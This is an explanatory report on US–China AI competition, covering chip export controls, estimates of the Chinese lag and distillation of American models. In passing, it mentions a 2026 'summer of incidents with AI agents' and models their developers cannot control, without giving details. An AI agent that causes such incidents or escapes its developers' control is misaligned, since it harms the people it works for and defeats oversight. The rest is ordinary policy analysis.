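# Does US–China competition set the pace of AI development, and can any one actor change it?

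## The competitors, the prize and the two questions

The United States and China are competing for the lead in artificial intelligence (AI). American companies build the most capable general-purpose systems, Chinese companies are some months behind, and both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. In debates about AI safety, this competition is the usual reason politicians and executives give for not slowing down. Their argument depends on two claims. The first is that the rivalry makes AI advance faster than it otherwise would. The second is that no single person, company or country can do much about it, because whoever slows down hands the lead to someone else. People tend to make the two claims together, but either could be true without the other.

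### The competitors

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Five American companies build models at or near the frontier: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Facebook's owner Meta, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Chinese companies that train large models include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), the e-commerce group Alibaba (Qwen), Tencent, MiniMax and the phone manufacturer Xiaomi. Washington accuses half a dozen firms, including the first four, of copying American models, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). Beijing calls the accusation unfounded.

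Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The leading American developers mostly sell access to their models and keep the parameters private. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition, says Chinese labs have recently begun to hold back their best models too.

The two countries are also pursuing different strategies. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an American strategy that concentrates capital and hardware on building the best possible model, and a Chinese one that spreads cheaper, "good enough" models through the economy and into foreign markets. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes a similar point, and attributes the pattern to constraints on the industry as well as to Beijing's policy. If that is right, the two countries are partly competing at different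 things, and Chinese success in factory automation need not push American companies to train larger models.

Both sides want chips from Nvidia, a Californian company. It designs the processors that most AI developers use, although Google and Amazon now make their own as well. Nvidia is the top US exporter of AI chips to China, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*, and it needs a licence from the US Department of Commerce to ship them. In the six months from December 2025, the department approved exports of nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD to Chinese companies, according to licensing data that a congressional committee released in November 2026. This trade puts Nvidia in a delicate political position. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that when Huang, the chief executive, resigned that November,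 President Trump publicly called for his return, and the board reinstated him the next day.

The two governments influence all these companies through subsidies, permits, chip rules and sometimes direct orders. Anthropic puts Beijing's spending on AI and semiconductors at tens of billions of dollars. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest frontier models, citing unspecified national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

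### What they hope to win

For the companies, the prize is first of all revenue, and Chinese competition already affects it. The Brussels Times opinion article *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* gives figures from OpenRouter, a service that forwards users' requests to many models. American models handled around 70% of its traffic in 2025 and closer to 30% a year later. Price is an obvious reason. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens (fragments of words), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $5. However, OpenRouter is only one service, and its figures measure traffic rather than income. American firms still dominate the expensive end of the market.

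The governments also want military advantage. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), US officials justify their chip controls by citing the weapons, military planning and autonomous systems that advanced computing makes possible. Anthropic claims that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. American companies have military ties too. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should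 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but that agreement concerns the use of AI and does not limit how fast it is developed.

Another part of the prize is influence over rules. The Trump administration's web page for its *AI Action Plan* describes a race for "global dominance" in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards". China founded its own intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2026.

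Some participants expect a larger prize, a decisive lead that comes from AI improving AI. In this mechanism, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, models take over part of the research that produces their successors, the successors arrive sooner and do more of the research, and a developer who starts a few months early pulls steadily further ahead. Anthropic argues along these lines that an advantage in computing turns into an advantage in methods, and that the United States could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the same paper it objects to the word "race" because the contest has no finish line. These positions are hard to reconcile, since a lead that keeps increasing itself is close to a finish line. Competitors also have a much stronger reason to hurry if someone can win for good than if the loser can catch up the following year. Anthropic has a commercial stake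 in the argument because it sells frontier models and favours tighter chip controls on its Chinese competitors.

### A short timeline

- July 2017: China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national AI plan. The English text, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), has targets for three dates: keeping in step with advanced levels by 2020, major theoretical breakthroughs by 2025, and by 2030 a position as the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The Council conceded that China lagged in core algorithms and high-end chips.
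- October 2022: the US Commerce Department introduced export controls, rules that restrict the sale to China of advanced chips and of the equipment for making them. The equipment rules covered factories producing logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, along with certain memory chips. A year later Washington tightened the limits, because Nvidia had designed products that fell just under the thresholds.
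- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem at length before it answers. In the same month the outgoing Biden administration extended chip licensing to the whole world, a rule that the Trump administration declined to enforce.
- Late 2025: Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, an advanced chip though not its best.
- September 2026: after a summer of incidents with AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, recounts. Chinese experts whom Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted in the state-run Global Times saw both American camps as trying to contain China. Later that month the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree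 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported.
- November 2026: Washington moved against Chinese firms that rent American chips in third countries, with a rule that it announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries need extra licences, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

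### How a frontier model is made, and what pace means

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers start with random values and let computers adjust them until the model predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous body of writing. Further rounds of training reward the model for working code, correct mathematics or useful answers. The process requires data, compute, algorithms and staff. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train a model and then run it for customers. Algorithms are the methods of training, and better ones produce a more capable model with the same chips. Developers need staff who can find better algorithms and choose which experiments are worth the computing time.

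Anthropic ranks compute first among the inputs to AI, arguing that the others count for little without it and that more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. The United States has a large advantage in compute. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), citing a Bloomberg broadcast, reports a tracker's estimate that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China 10%. Roughly a third of China's share comes from domestic chips, a third from legally imported chips, and a third from smuggled chips. The researcher behind the estimate called it uncertain, especially for smuggling.

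Chinese developers make up some of the difference with cheaper models. Kumari cites data from the measurement firm Larridin indicating that recent GLM and Kimi models could handle about 75% of engineering tasks at around a fifth of the cost of American models, which kept their advantage on the hardest work. Chinese developers may also make up some of the difference through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is one example of a wider benefit that can be called drafting, after the cyclist who saves effort by riding behind another. A follower progresses with fewer resources because a leader has already shown what works.

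In this report, pace means how fast the capability of the best models rises, by some stated measure. One common measure combines many tests into an index and counts the points gained per year. Another tracks the length of the tasks that models complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work, and counts the months until that length doubles. These two measures can give different results. A single test is worse than either because models soon reach its maximum score, and their scores then stop rising even as their capability improves.

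Lag is the number of months between a capability appearing in the leader's models and appearing in the follower's. When both sides improve at the same steady pace, the gap in index points is that pace multiplied by the lag. If the index rises 15 points a year and the follower is eight months behind, the gap is 10 points. If both sides double their pace and the follower stays eight months behind, the gap widens to 20 points. A report that China is "closing the gap" may therefore refer to points or months. Neither measure shows what causes the pace, since the gap can be large or small whether both sides are improving quickly or slowly.

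### The chain that the race claim needs

Rivalry speeds up AI development only if four things happen in order. One side advances, or appears to. Decision-makers on the other side notice. They respond by changing funding, access to chips, or rules. That change makes AI capability rise sooner than it otherwise would have.

Official documents support the middle of this chain fairly well in both directions. In its 2017 plan, the State Council said that the major developed countries were making AI a national strategy and that China had to do the same. Five years later Thea Rozman Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, defended the chip controls on the grounds that China "seeks to become a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030", the plan's target date. The United States has also taken measures meant to speed up AI development at home. Below its statement about global dominance,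 the White House lists a January 2025 executive order that removes "barriers to American leadership" and a July 2025 order that accelerates permits for data centres.

The last link is much harder to document. An order to issue permits faster does not prove that any data centre opened earlier, and local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 American projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Brussels Times article. Some responses to a rival are also meant to slow development. The controls of 2022 exist to hold China back, and in November 2026 Tencent and Z.ai both delayed new models as chips grew scarcer. Rivalry can therefore speed up development in one country and slow it in the other, and its effect on the frontier is the net result. Rivalry could also bring releases forward without making capability grow any faster. Anthropic warns that a close race would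 press companies to release models sooner and with fewer precautions, but firms could do this merely by shortening the weeks between finishing a model and selling it.

### Two questions, and two kinds of race

The two questions are how much speed the rivalry adds and how much one actor could take away. Answering either means comparing what happened with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the person, policy or rival in question. If the index rises 15 points a year and would have risen 12 without competition from China, the rivalry adds 3 points, or a fifth of the total. Researchers can measure the 15, but they have to infer the 12 because nobody can observe the counterfactual, and nearly all the disagreement is about that inferred number.

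It also depends on what "without" means. The word could mean that China has no AI industry, that it has one but American leaders ignore it, or that the two governments have agreed on limits. The first would remove a threat, but also the open-weight models and published methods that American developers learn from. An estimate that doesn't state which alternative it assumes is hard to check and can easily be inflated.

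How much one actor can change the pace depends partly on how its rivals respond. Suppose one company would reach some capability in January and its nearest rival would reach it in April. If the first company stops and the second carries on exactly as before, the capability arrives three months later. But the second company would probably not carry on as before. It might hire the first company's engineers, win its customers, buy its chips and arrive in March. Or it might have been relying on the leader's progress and, without it, arrive in July. The effect also depends on the kind of action. A company that pauses alone practises unilateral restraint, since its rivals remain free to continue, whereas a president who signs a law may slow every company in the country at once.

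This is why either claim can be true without the other. China might add a great deal of speed, and one government could still remove much of it, for instance by restricting the supply of chips. Or China might add very little, and a company that paused might still achieve nothing because four other American companies are competing for the same customers.

That last possibility depends on the difference between two competitions that the phrase "AI race" combines, one among American companies and one between the United States and China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would compete with each other even if China had no AI industry. They draw on the same investors, engineers and chip supplier, and the US government could limit how fast all of them develop AI. No authority can impose a limit on both countries, so they would have to agree to one, and each would need a way to check that the other kept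 it.

Amodei's proposal of September 2026 shows how the commercial and national contests interact. He wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate on pacing, which means deliberately raising capability more slowly than they could, without stopping. But he accepts, in Kumari's summary, that they can do so only within the lead they hold over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise move ahead. On that view, commercial competition sets the speed today and national competition sets the minimum speed. JPMorganChase expects the two to grow harder to separate as each company's success comes to depend more on its country's. For now, an American company's behaviour should still show which contest drives it. If the national one does, the company should speed up after a Chinese advance; if the commercial one does, it should respond to its American rivals, whatever happens in China.

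## Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese AI

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. The estimates vary with the tests researchers choose, the models they compare and how they convert score differences into months. The gap in compute is much larger. The leading American labs have roughly 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, so Chinese models are better than their developers' chips alone would predict. Much of the dispute over the gap is about how far access to American models explains this.

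### The lag in months

A common starting point is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains it, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025. The gap was never shorter than four months and peaked at 14, the time it took a Chinese developer to pass OpenAI's GPT-4. Every model at the top of the index in that period was American.

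For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model so far and finds the last date when the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 in September 2025. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April, so the gap was about five months on the day Alibaba released its model. The measured gap then grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, so it is larger just before a big Chinese release than just after. The scores are also uncertain. The confidence interval for DeepSeek-V3.2 is about six points wide, and Epoch finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so six points equal about five months of progress. The three-year average is therefore more reliable than any single comparison.

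Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whatever their country. It finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months, or 8 index points, behind on average. An earlier version of the comparison gave three months and about 7 points. The open-weight group includes American and European models, but people often quote these figures as if they described China, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. The figures don't show that China's lag has fallen from seven months to four. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap should also take about seven months to close, not four. The mismatch is probably partly because progress comes in jumps. When an American company releases a much better model, the gap in points widens at once, while the count of months starts from zero.

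Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reached a similar figure for open-weight models by measuring the length of tasks that models can complete instead of index points. It estimated a lag of 4.4 months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla calculated that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, open models would take the lead in roughly a year. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy.

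Government testers disagree about how far Chinese models lag and whether the gap is growing or shrinking. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek's V4 Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The institute's range for most of 2025 was six to ten months. Its American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the same DeepSeek model and found that it was about eight months behind and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted that result with an index from the measurement firm Artificial Analysis, which showed a roughly constant gap, and cautioned that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

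By the end of 2026, estimates of the gap had risen again. Epoch put Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which suggested that newer American releases could widen the gap to nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index, the leading American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese model 47. Part of that difference comes from recent changes to the index's tests, which lowered Chinese scores somewhat.

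### Why the estimates disagree

By contrast, the *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), describes the performance gap as "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 Arena points. In May 2023 the American lead was more than 300 points.

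The 2.7% figure means very little because Arena ratings, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero point, and only the differences between them are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave Arena's predictions unchanged but turn the 2.7% into 1.6%. By the standard chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the cheaper GPT-5 mini at about the same rate. Those two models are almost six points apart on Epoch's index, or about five months of frontier progress. One pair of models is not enough to convert Arena leads into months, but it shows that voters can be almost evenly split between two models that are several months apart.

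Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) lists Arena scores of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. Each company's score was closer to that of an American competitor than to that of the Chinese model Dola-Seed.

Much of the disagreement about the gap comes from the choice of test. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that an American lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) was more cautious in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. A joint assessment by the American and British governments had found K3 closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. DeepSeek's V4 Pro also had uneven results in CAISI's tests, nearly matching the top American models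 in mathematics but performing like the older GPT-5 in abstract reasoning and software development.

Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks. In its technical report, DeepSeek compared V4 Pro with much newer American models than CAISI did in its private testing. The blogger gleech suggests that Chinese models may generally do less well on tasks they have not seen before. If so, public benchmarks understate the lag.

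Relying on release dates probably also understates the American lead. Epoch dates each model by its public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often use their most capable models internally for months first, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, adds two months to the American lead for this reason, which would raise Epoch's estimate from seven months to nine. The two-month figure is a personal estimate. The extra lead matters most if a company uses the unreleased model to speed up its own research.

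Epoch's method measures the age of the American models that today's Chinese models match. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, instead defines the gap as the time one country needs to develop the same capabilities as the other. Nobody can know that time for the newest American model until a Chinese model catches up, and it could turn out longer or shorter than seven months.

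### Compute, chips and money

Published ratios of American to Chinese compute range from seven to 50 because they measure different things. The national shares given earlier, 70% and 10%, imply a ratio of seven. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, puts the ratio between the top American labs and the Chinese labs at 16, including the compute that the Chinese labs rent abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. The ratio between the labs is the most relevant to how fast the frontier advances, because chips used for other purposes do not train frontier models.

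80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, including more than a million graphics cards in 2026 that fall just under the export limits. They get others from smugglers, and one smuggling network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. But they get the most computing power by renting it. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. Most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months.

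Chinese chips are a partial substitute for American ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies two bottlenecks: China cannot cheaply manufacture advanced chips at scale, and the software for its chips is unstable and poorly documented. Memory is also scarce. Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips. The chip shortage limits sales of AI models as well as their training. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek admitted that it did not have enough chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers.

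The financial gap is just as large. According to Stanford figures reported by crypto.news, private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures exclude state funding, which is substantial in China, so the ratio for total investment is smaller. Still, Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese startups were short of capital as well as compute. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

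### From 16 times the compute to a 13-month lead

IFP has tried to explain why such a large gap in resources produces such a small gap in capability, and ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both recount its reasoning. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the previous step took, so a given ratio of compute corresponds to a given number of months. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, IFP estimates that the Americans' 16-fold advantage in compute should give them a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each doubling.

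Testers observe a lead only about half that long. To explain the difference, IFP uses the limited experimental evidence to estimate that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of the 13 months by distilling American models. At 3.25 months per doubling, that equals two doublings of compute, which agrees with 80,000 Hours' remark that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The remaining lag of 6.5 months is almost exactly what the benchmarks show.

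This result is tentative because it depends heavily on the starting compute ratio. With ten times the compute instead of 16, the same rule gives a lead of about 11 months, and with seven times it gives nine. If the compute advantage were worth only nine months and distillation made up 6.5 of them, China would be less than three months behind, which almost no evaluation supports.

ChinaTalk suspects that following the leader, or "drafting", saves China somewhat more than 6.5 months in total. American labs pay high prices for new datasets and for training environments where a model practises a task and is scored, and vendors often sell the same material months later for much less. Chinese researchers can also read about promising techniques, and spies can steal methods or whole models. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind without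 drafting.

That summary leaves out ChinaTalk's own correction for release dates. If the real lag is nine months, drafting has to account for only four of IFP's 13 months. If drafting nevertheless shortens the lag by more than 6.5 months, an independent China would be over 15 months behind, and compute alone must account for a longer lag than IFP thinks. Both adjustments could be right, but then the 13-month figure would be too low. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft puts the gap at three to six months and estimates that it could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

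### The evidence on distillation

Chinese companies have almost certainly used American models on a large scale, though most of the evidence comes from the American companies themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them and concentrated on coding. By September Anthropic had reported that five Chinese firms gathered more than 180 million messages in five months, including 151 million by Alibaba, which targeted software engineering and long tasks. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, also cited OpenAI's and Google's accounts of distillation.

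These companies would benefit from restrictions on their Chinese competitors. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that distillation is a widely accepted industry technique that American firms have relabelled as theft. The firms do distill their own models, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) acknowledges, but their complaint is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

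Distillation saves effort because American labs now spend more than half their compute on methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and learns from its successes. A follower can skip much of that search by imitating the finished answers. When DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, the largest of them scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark, against R1's 97.3%. On difficult science questions it scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%, and the smallest model scored only 33.8%. From this and similar cases, *Keeping up with the GPTs* tentatively concludes that distillation can make compute go several times further, though probably not ten times. That fits IFP's factor of four, but both estimates draw on the R1 experiments, so they don't independently confirm each other.

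Other writers think distillation has a much smaller effect. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that data from frontier models gives a new model a good start in reasoning but denies that this data is the main source of Chinese progress. War on the Rocks (2026) attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and argues that ending distillation would slow Chinese developers but not stop them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined what the three companies in Anthropic's February disclosure had used Claude for and judged the impact "very mixed". The number of messages is a poor measure of their value, and nobody outside the labs knows how much use went undetected.

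A better test of how much distillation matters may be under way. American companies have begun to hide their models' full reasoning and block suspicious accounts, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data reaching distillers by 90–99%. If distillation shortens the lag by 6.5 months, the lag should grow towards a year as the old data becomes outdated. If Beren is right, it should barely change. The result will be hard to interpret because the US government restricted rented chips at about the same time. Some useful data also still gets through. A developer who pays for Claude can see the code it writes and the actions it takes, and Chinese labs can run that code and train on whatever works. They seem to have copied most in coding, where they are also closest to the frontier.

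### Whether Chinese labs simply use compute better

Alternatively, a shortage of chips may have made Chinese developers more efficient. DeepSeek trained R1 with roughly a tenth of the computation that Epoch very tentatively estimates OpenAI used for o1, and it has published methods that save memory and simplify training. A lab with few chips also has good reason to risk an unusual design, whereas a failed experiment at the largest scale is extremely expensive.

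*Keeping up with the GPTs* accepts all this but doubts that it can offset a tenfold disadvantage. Labs find new algorithms through experiments, which use most of their compute, so a lab with more chips can try more ideas. Some methods also save a larger share of compute at larger scale. American labs pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs, and they probably have the best talent. A more efficient method closes the gap only if American labs can't adopt it, and Chinese labs publish much of their work.

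The reply is convincing against the claim that Chinese labs innovate faster than American ones, but weaker against the more modest claim that skilled engineers recover a few of the missing months. IFP's calculation has no separate entry for their contribution. When a Chinese team works out from a few public hints how o1 reasons, it is both copying and doing original research, and no benchmark can show how much of the result comes from each.

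### A follower that depends on the leader

Some Chinese executives are worried about dependence. *The Imitation Trap*, published by the newsletter AI Under Heaven, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly did so partly out of fear of the White House and partly because copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would hardly allow ByteDance to overtake. In 2024 DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that China would "forever be a follower" unless it became more original. One source told the newsletter that DeepSeek might have been working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not appeared.

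The seven-month lag measures how far behind China is while it can learn from American models, rent American chips and read about American discoveries. If IFP is even roughly right, part of the Chinese progress that alarms Washington comes from American progress a few months earlier. Politicians who treat the seven months as the time China would need to catch up if the United States stood still are assuming that the two countries advance independently. A Chinese lab that caught up would have no stronger model to copy. It would have to make its own discoveries with far fewer chips, and we can't tell from any of these measurements how fast it would then advance.

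## What leaders and companies in both countries say about a race

American companies and officials have warned about an AI race with China since 2017, often when arguing for policies they had other reasons to want. Many of them probably believe the warning, and there is good evidence for some of the dangers they describe. Chinese leaders also treat AI as a contest between great powers, but their published plans are mostly about using it throughout the economy. Several Chinese companies nevertheless aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most tasks people do.

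Speeches, plans and lobbying papers show how people justify a decision, which is not always what caused it. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025, the same day that DeepSeek released R1. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quotes David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, arguing afterwards that R1 showed Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had hampered American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. But R1 can hardly have caused a decision made the day it came out.

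### How the argument took hold

Fear of losing to China spread in Washington after the State Council published its AI plan in July 2017. That November Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that China would catch up with the US by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030, according to the AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*. He was wrong at least about 2025, when every model at the top of Epoch's index was still American. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in government money to compete with it. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that one official later concluded that the claim about China was just a sales pitch.

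Schmidt had more influence on policy. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress established in 2018. In its 2021 final report, the commission called for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked for the commission, was among the officials who prepared the October 2022 chip controls.

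OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after those controls, and senior members of the Biden administration became more worried about AGI. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular among them: AGI was only a few years away, it would arrive suddenly, and the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage. In January 2025 Axios reported that every background conversation with Biden's top officials had returned to the subject of China. Background conversations are somewhat better evidence of belief than speeches, although these officials still knew they were talking to reporters. The controls also cost American chip companies sales, so the administration wasn't simply giving the industry what it asked for.

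Trump's advisers still saw a race with China but defined winning differently. Sriram Krishnan, one of them, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. For Sacks, winning meant that the world would run on American technology instead of Chinese technology. By that definition, selling chips to China can look sensible, because Chinese developers who depend on American chips have less reason to buy Chinese ones. Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips, agrees. The Biden administration saw the same rivalry but adopted the opposite policy on chip sales, so the rivalry alone cannot explain either choice. Officials' views on AGI and on which companies to listen to must also have mattered.

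### What companies have used it for

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, compiled the most detailed record of the argument's early use. It found that companies and their allies cited China to oppose antitrust and privacy laws and to ask for public money.

In 2018 a photographer took a picture of the notes that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had brought to a congressional hearing. If senators raised breaking up the company, he planned to answer that American technology firms were a key national asset and that breaking them up would strengthen Chinese ones. In 2021 an industry group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google published a paper presenting four antitrust bills as threats to national security. Twelve former security officials followed with a similar letter. Politico later found that all 12 had ties to organisations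 funded by or linked to large technology companies.

These ties don't prove that the officials were insincere, but some of the claims were doubtful. Sheryl Sandberg, Zuckerberg's deputy, said in 2019 that nobody was going to break up the Chinese companies, but within a few years Beijing was enforcing its antitrust law against Alibaba and Tencent. Opponents of American privacy laws argued that Chinese companies could use personal data without restriction, but China was passing data protection laws, though it may enforce them unevenly. In a July 2021 executive order, the Biden administration drew the opposite conclusion, declaring that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home.

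As AI became more capable, companies used the same argument against rules for AI itself. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month gained helps national security more than any reduction in risk from oversight could. His examples include companies' submissions to the government in March 2025 for the White House's AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that state laws could weaken national security, and Google asked for federal rules to override them. Anthropic, which usually favours more regulation than its competitors, asked the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and connected every proposal to it, including looser copyright rules for training data.

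The industry has also spent money to bring this argument into politics. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later launched a campaign fund that raised over $100 million to support industry-friendly candidates. The argument does not always succeed. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws said the United States would lose the race without it, but Congress did not enact the ban.

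Defence contractors have used the race argument to ask for contracts. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that brings new technology into warfare fastest wins. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI won a $249 million contract. These sums matter to Scale AI but are small beside the investment that funds frontier models. Stanford's figure for private American AI investment is about 160 times the Pentagon's request.

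The AI Now Institute, Transformer and Abiri all set out to document how people who gain from the argument use it, and they found many examples. Facebook, however, would have opposed its own break-up whatever happened in China. None of the three studied a representative sample of AI policy decisions, so their examples don't show how often the argument changed the result.

Abiri also disputes the reasoning behind the Regulation Sacrifice, which he says makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation slows companies substantially, and the speed gained by avoiding it makes the country safer. He denies that leads last, because the performance gap between the two countries shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That is weak evidence, since it is hard to infer the lag in months from such percentages, and American companies have stayed ahead for years even though each advance spreads quickly. His case that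 regulation need not slow innovation relies heavily on environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI. His objection to the third condition is stronger. If faster development produces models that help people make biological weapons or that their developers cannot control, being first doesn't protect the country that built them.

### Reasons to take the fear seriously

Anthropic has made one of the fullest cases for worrying about a Chinese lead in AI. The argument serves the company's interests, but it can still be correct, and parts of it don't depend on trusting the company. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and Anthropic expects powerful AI to remove much of that need. Chinese security agencies have already combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications in Xinjiang, a region where they repress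 ethnic minorities. Better models would make this kind of surveillance cheaper and easier to extend.

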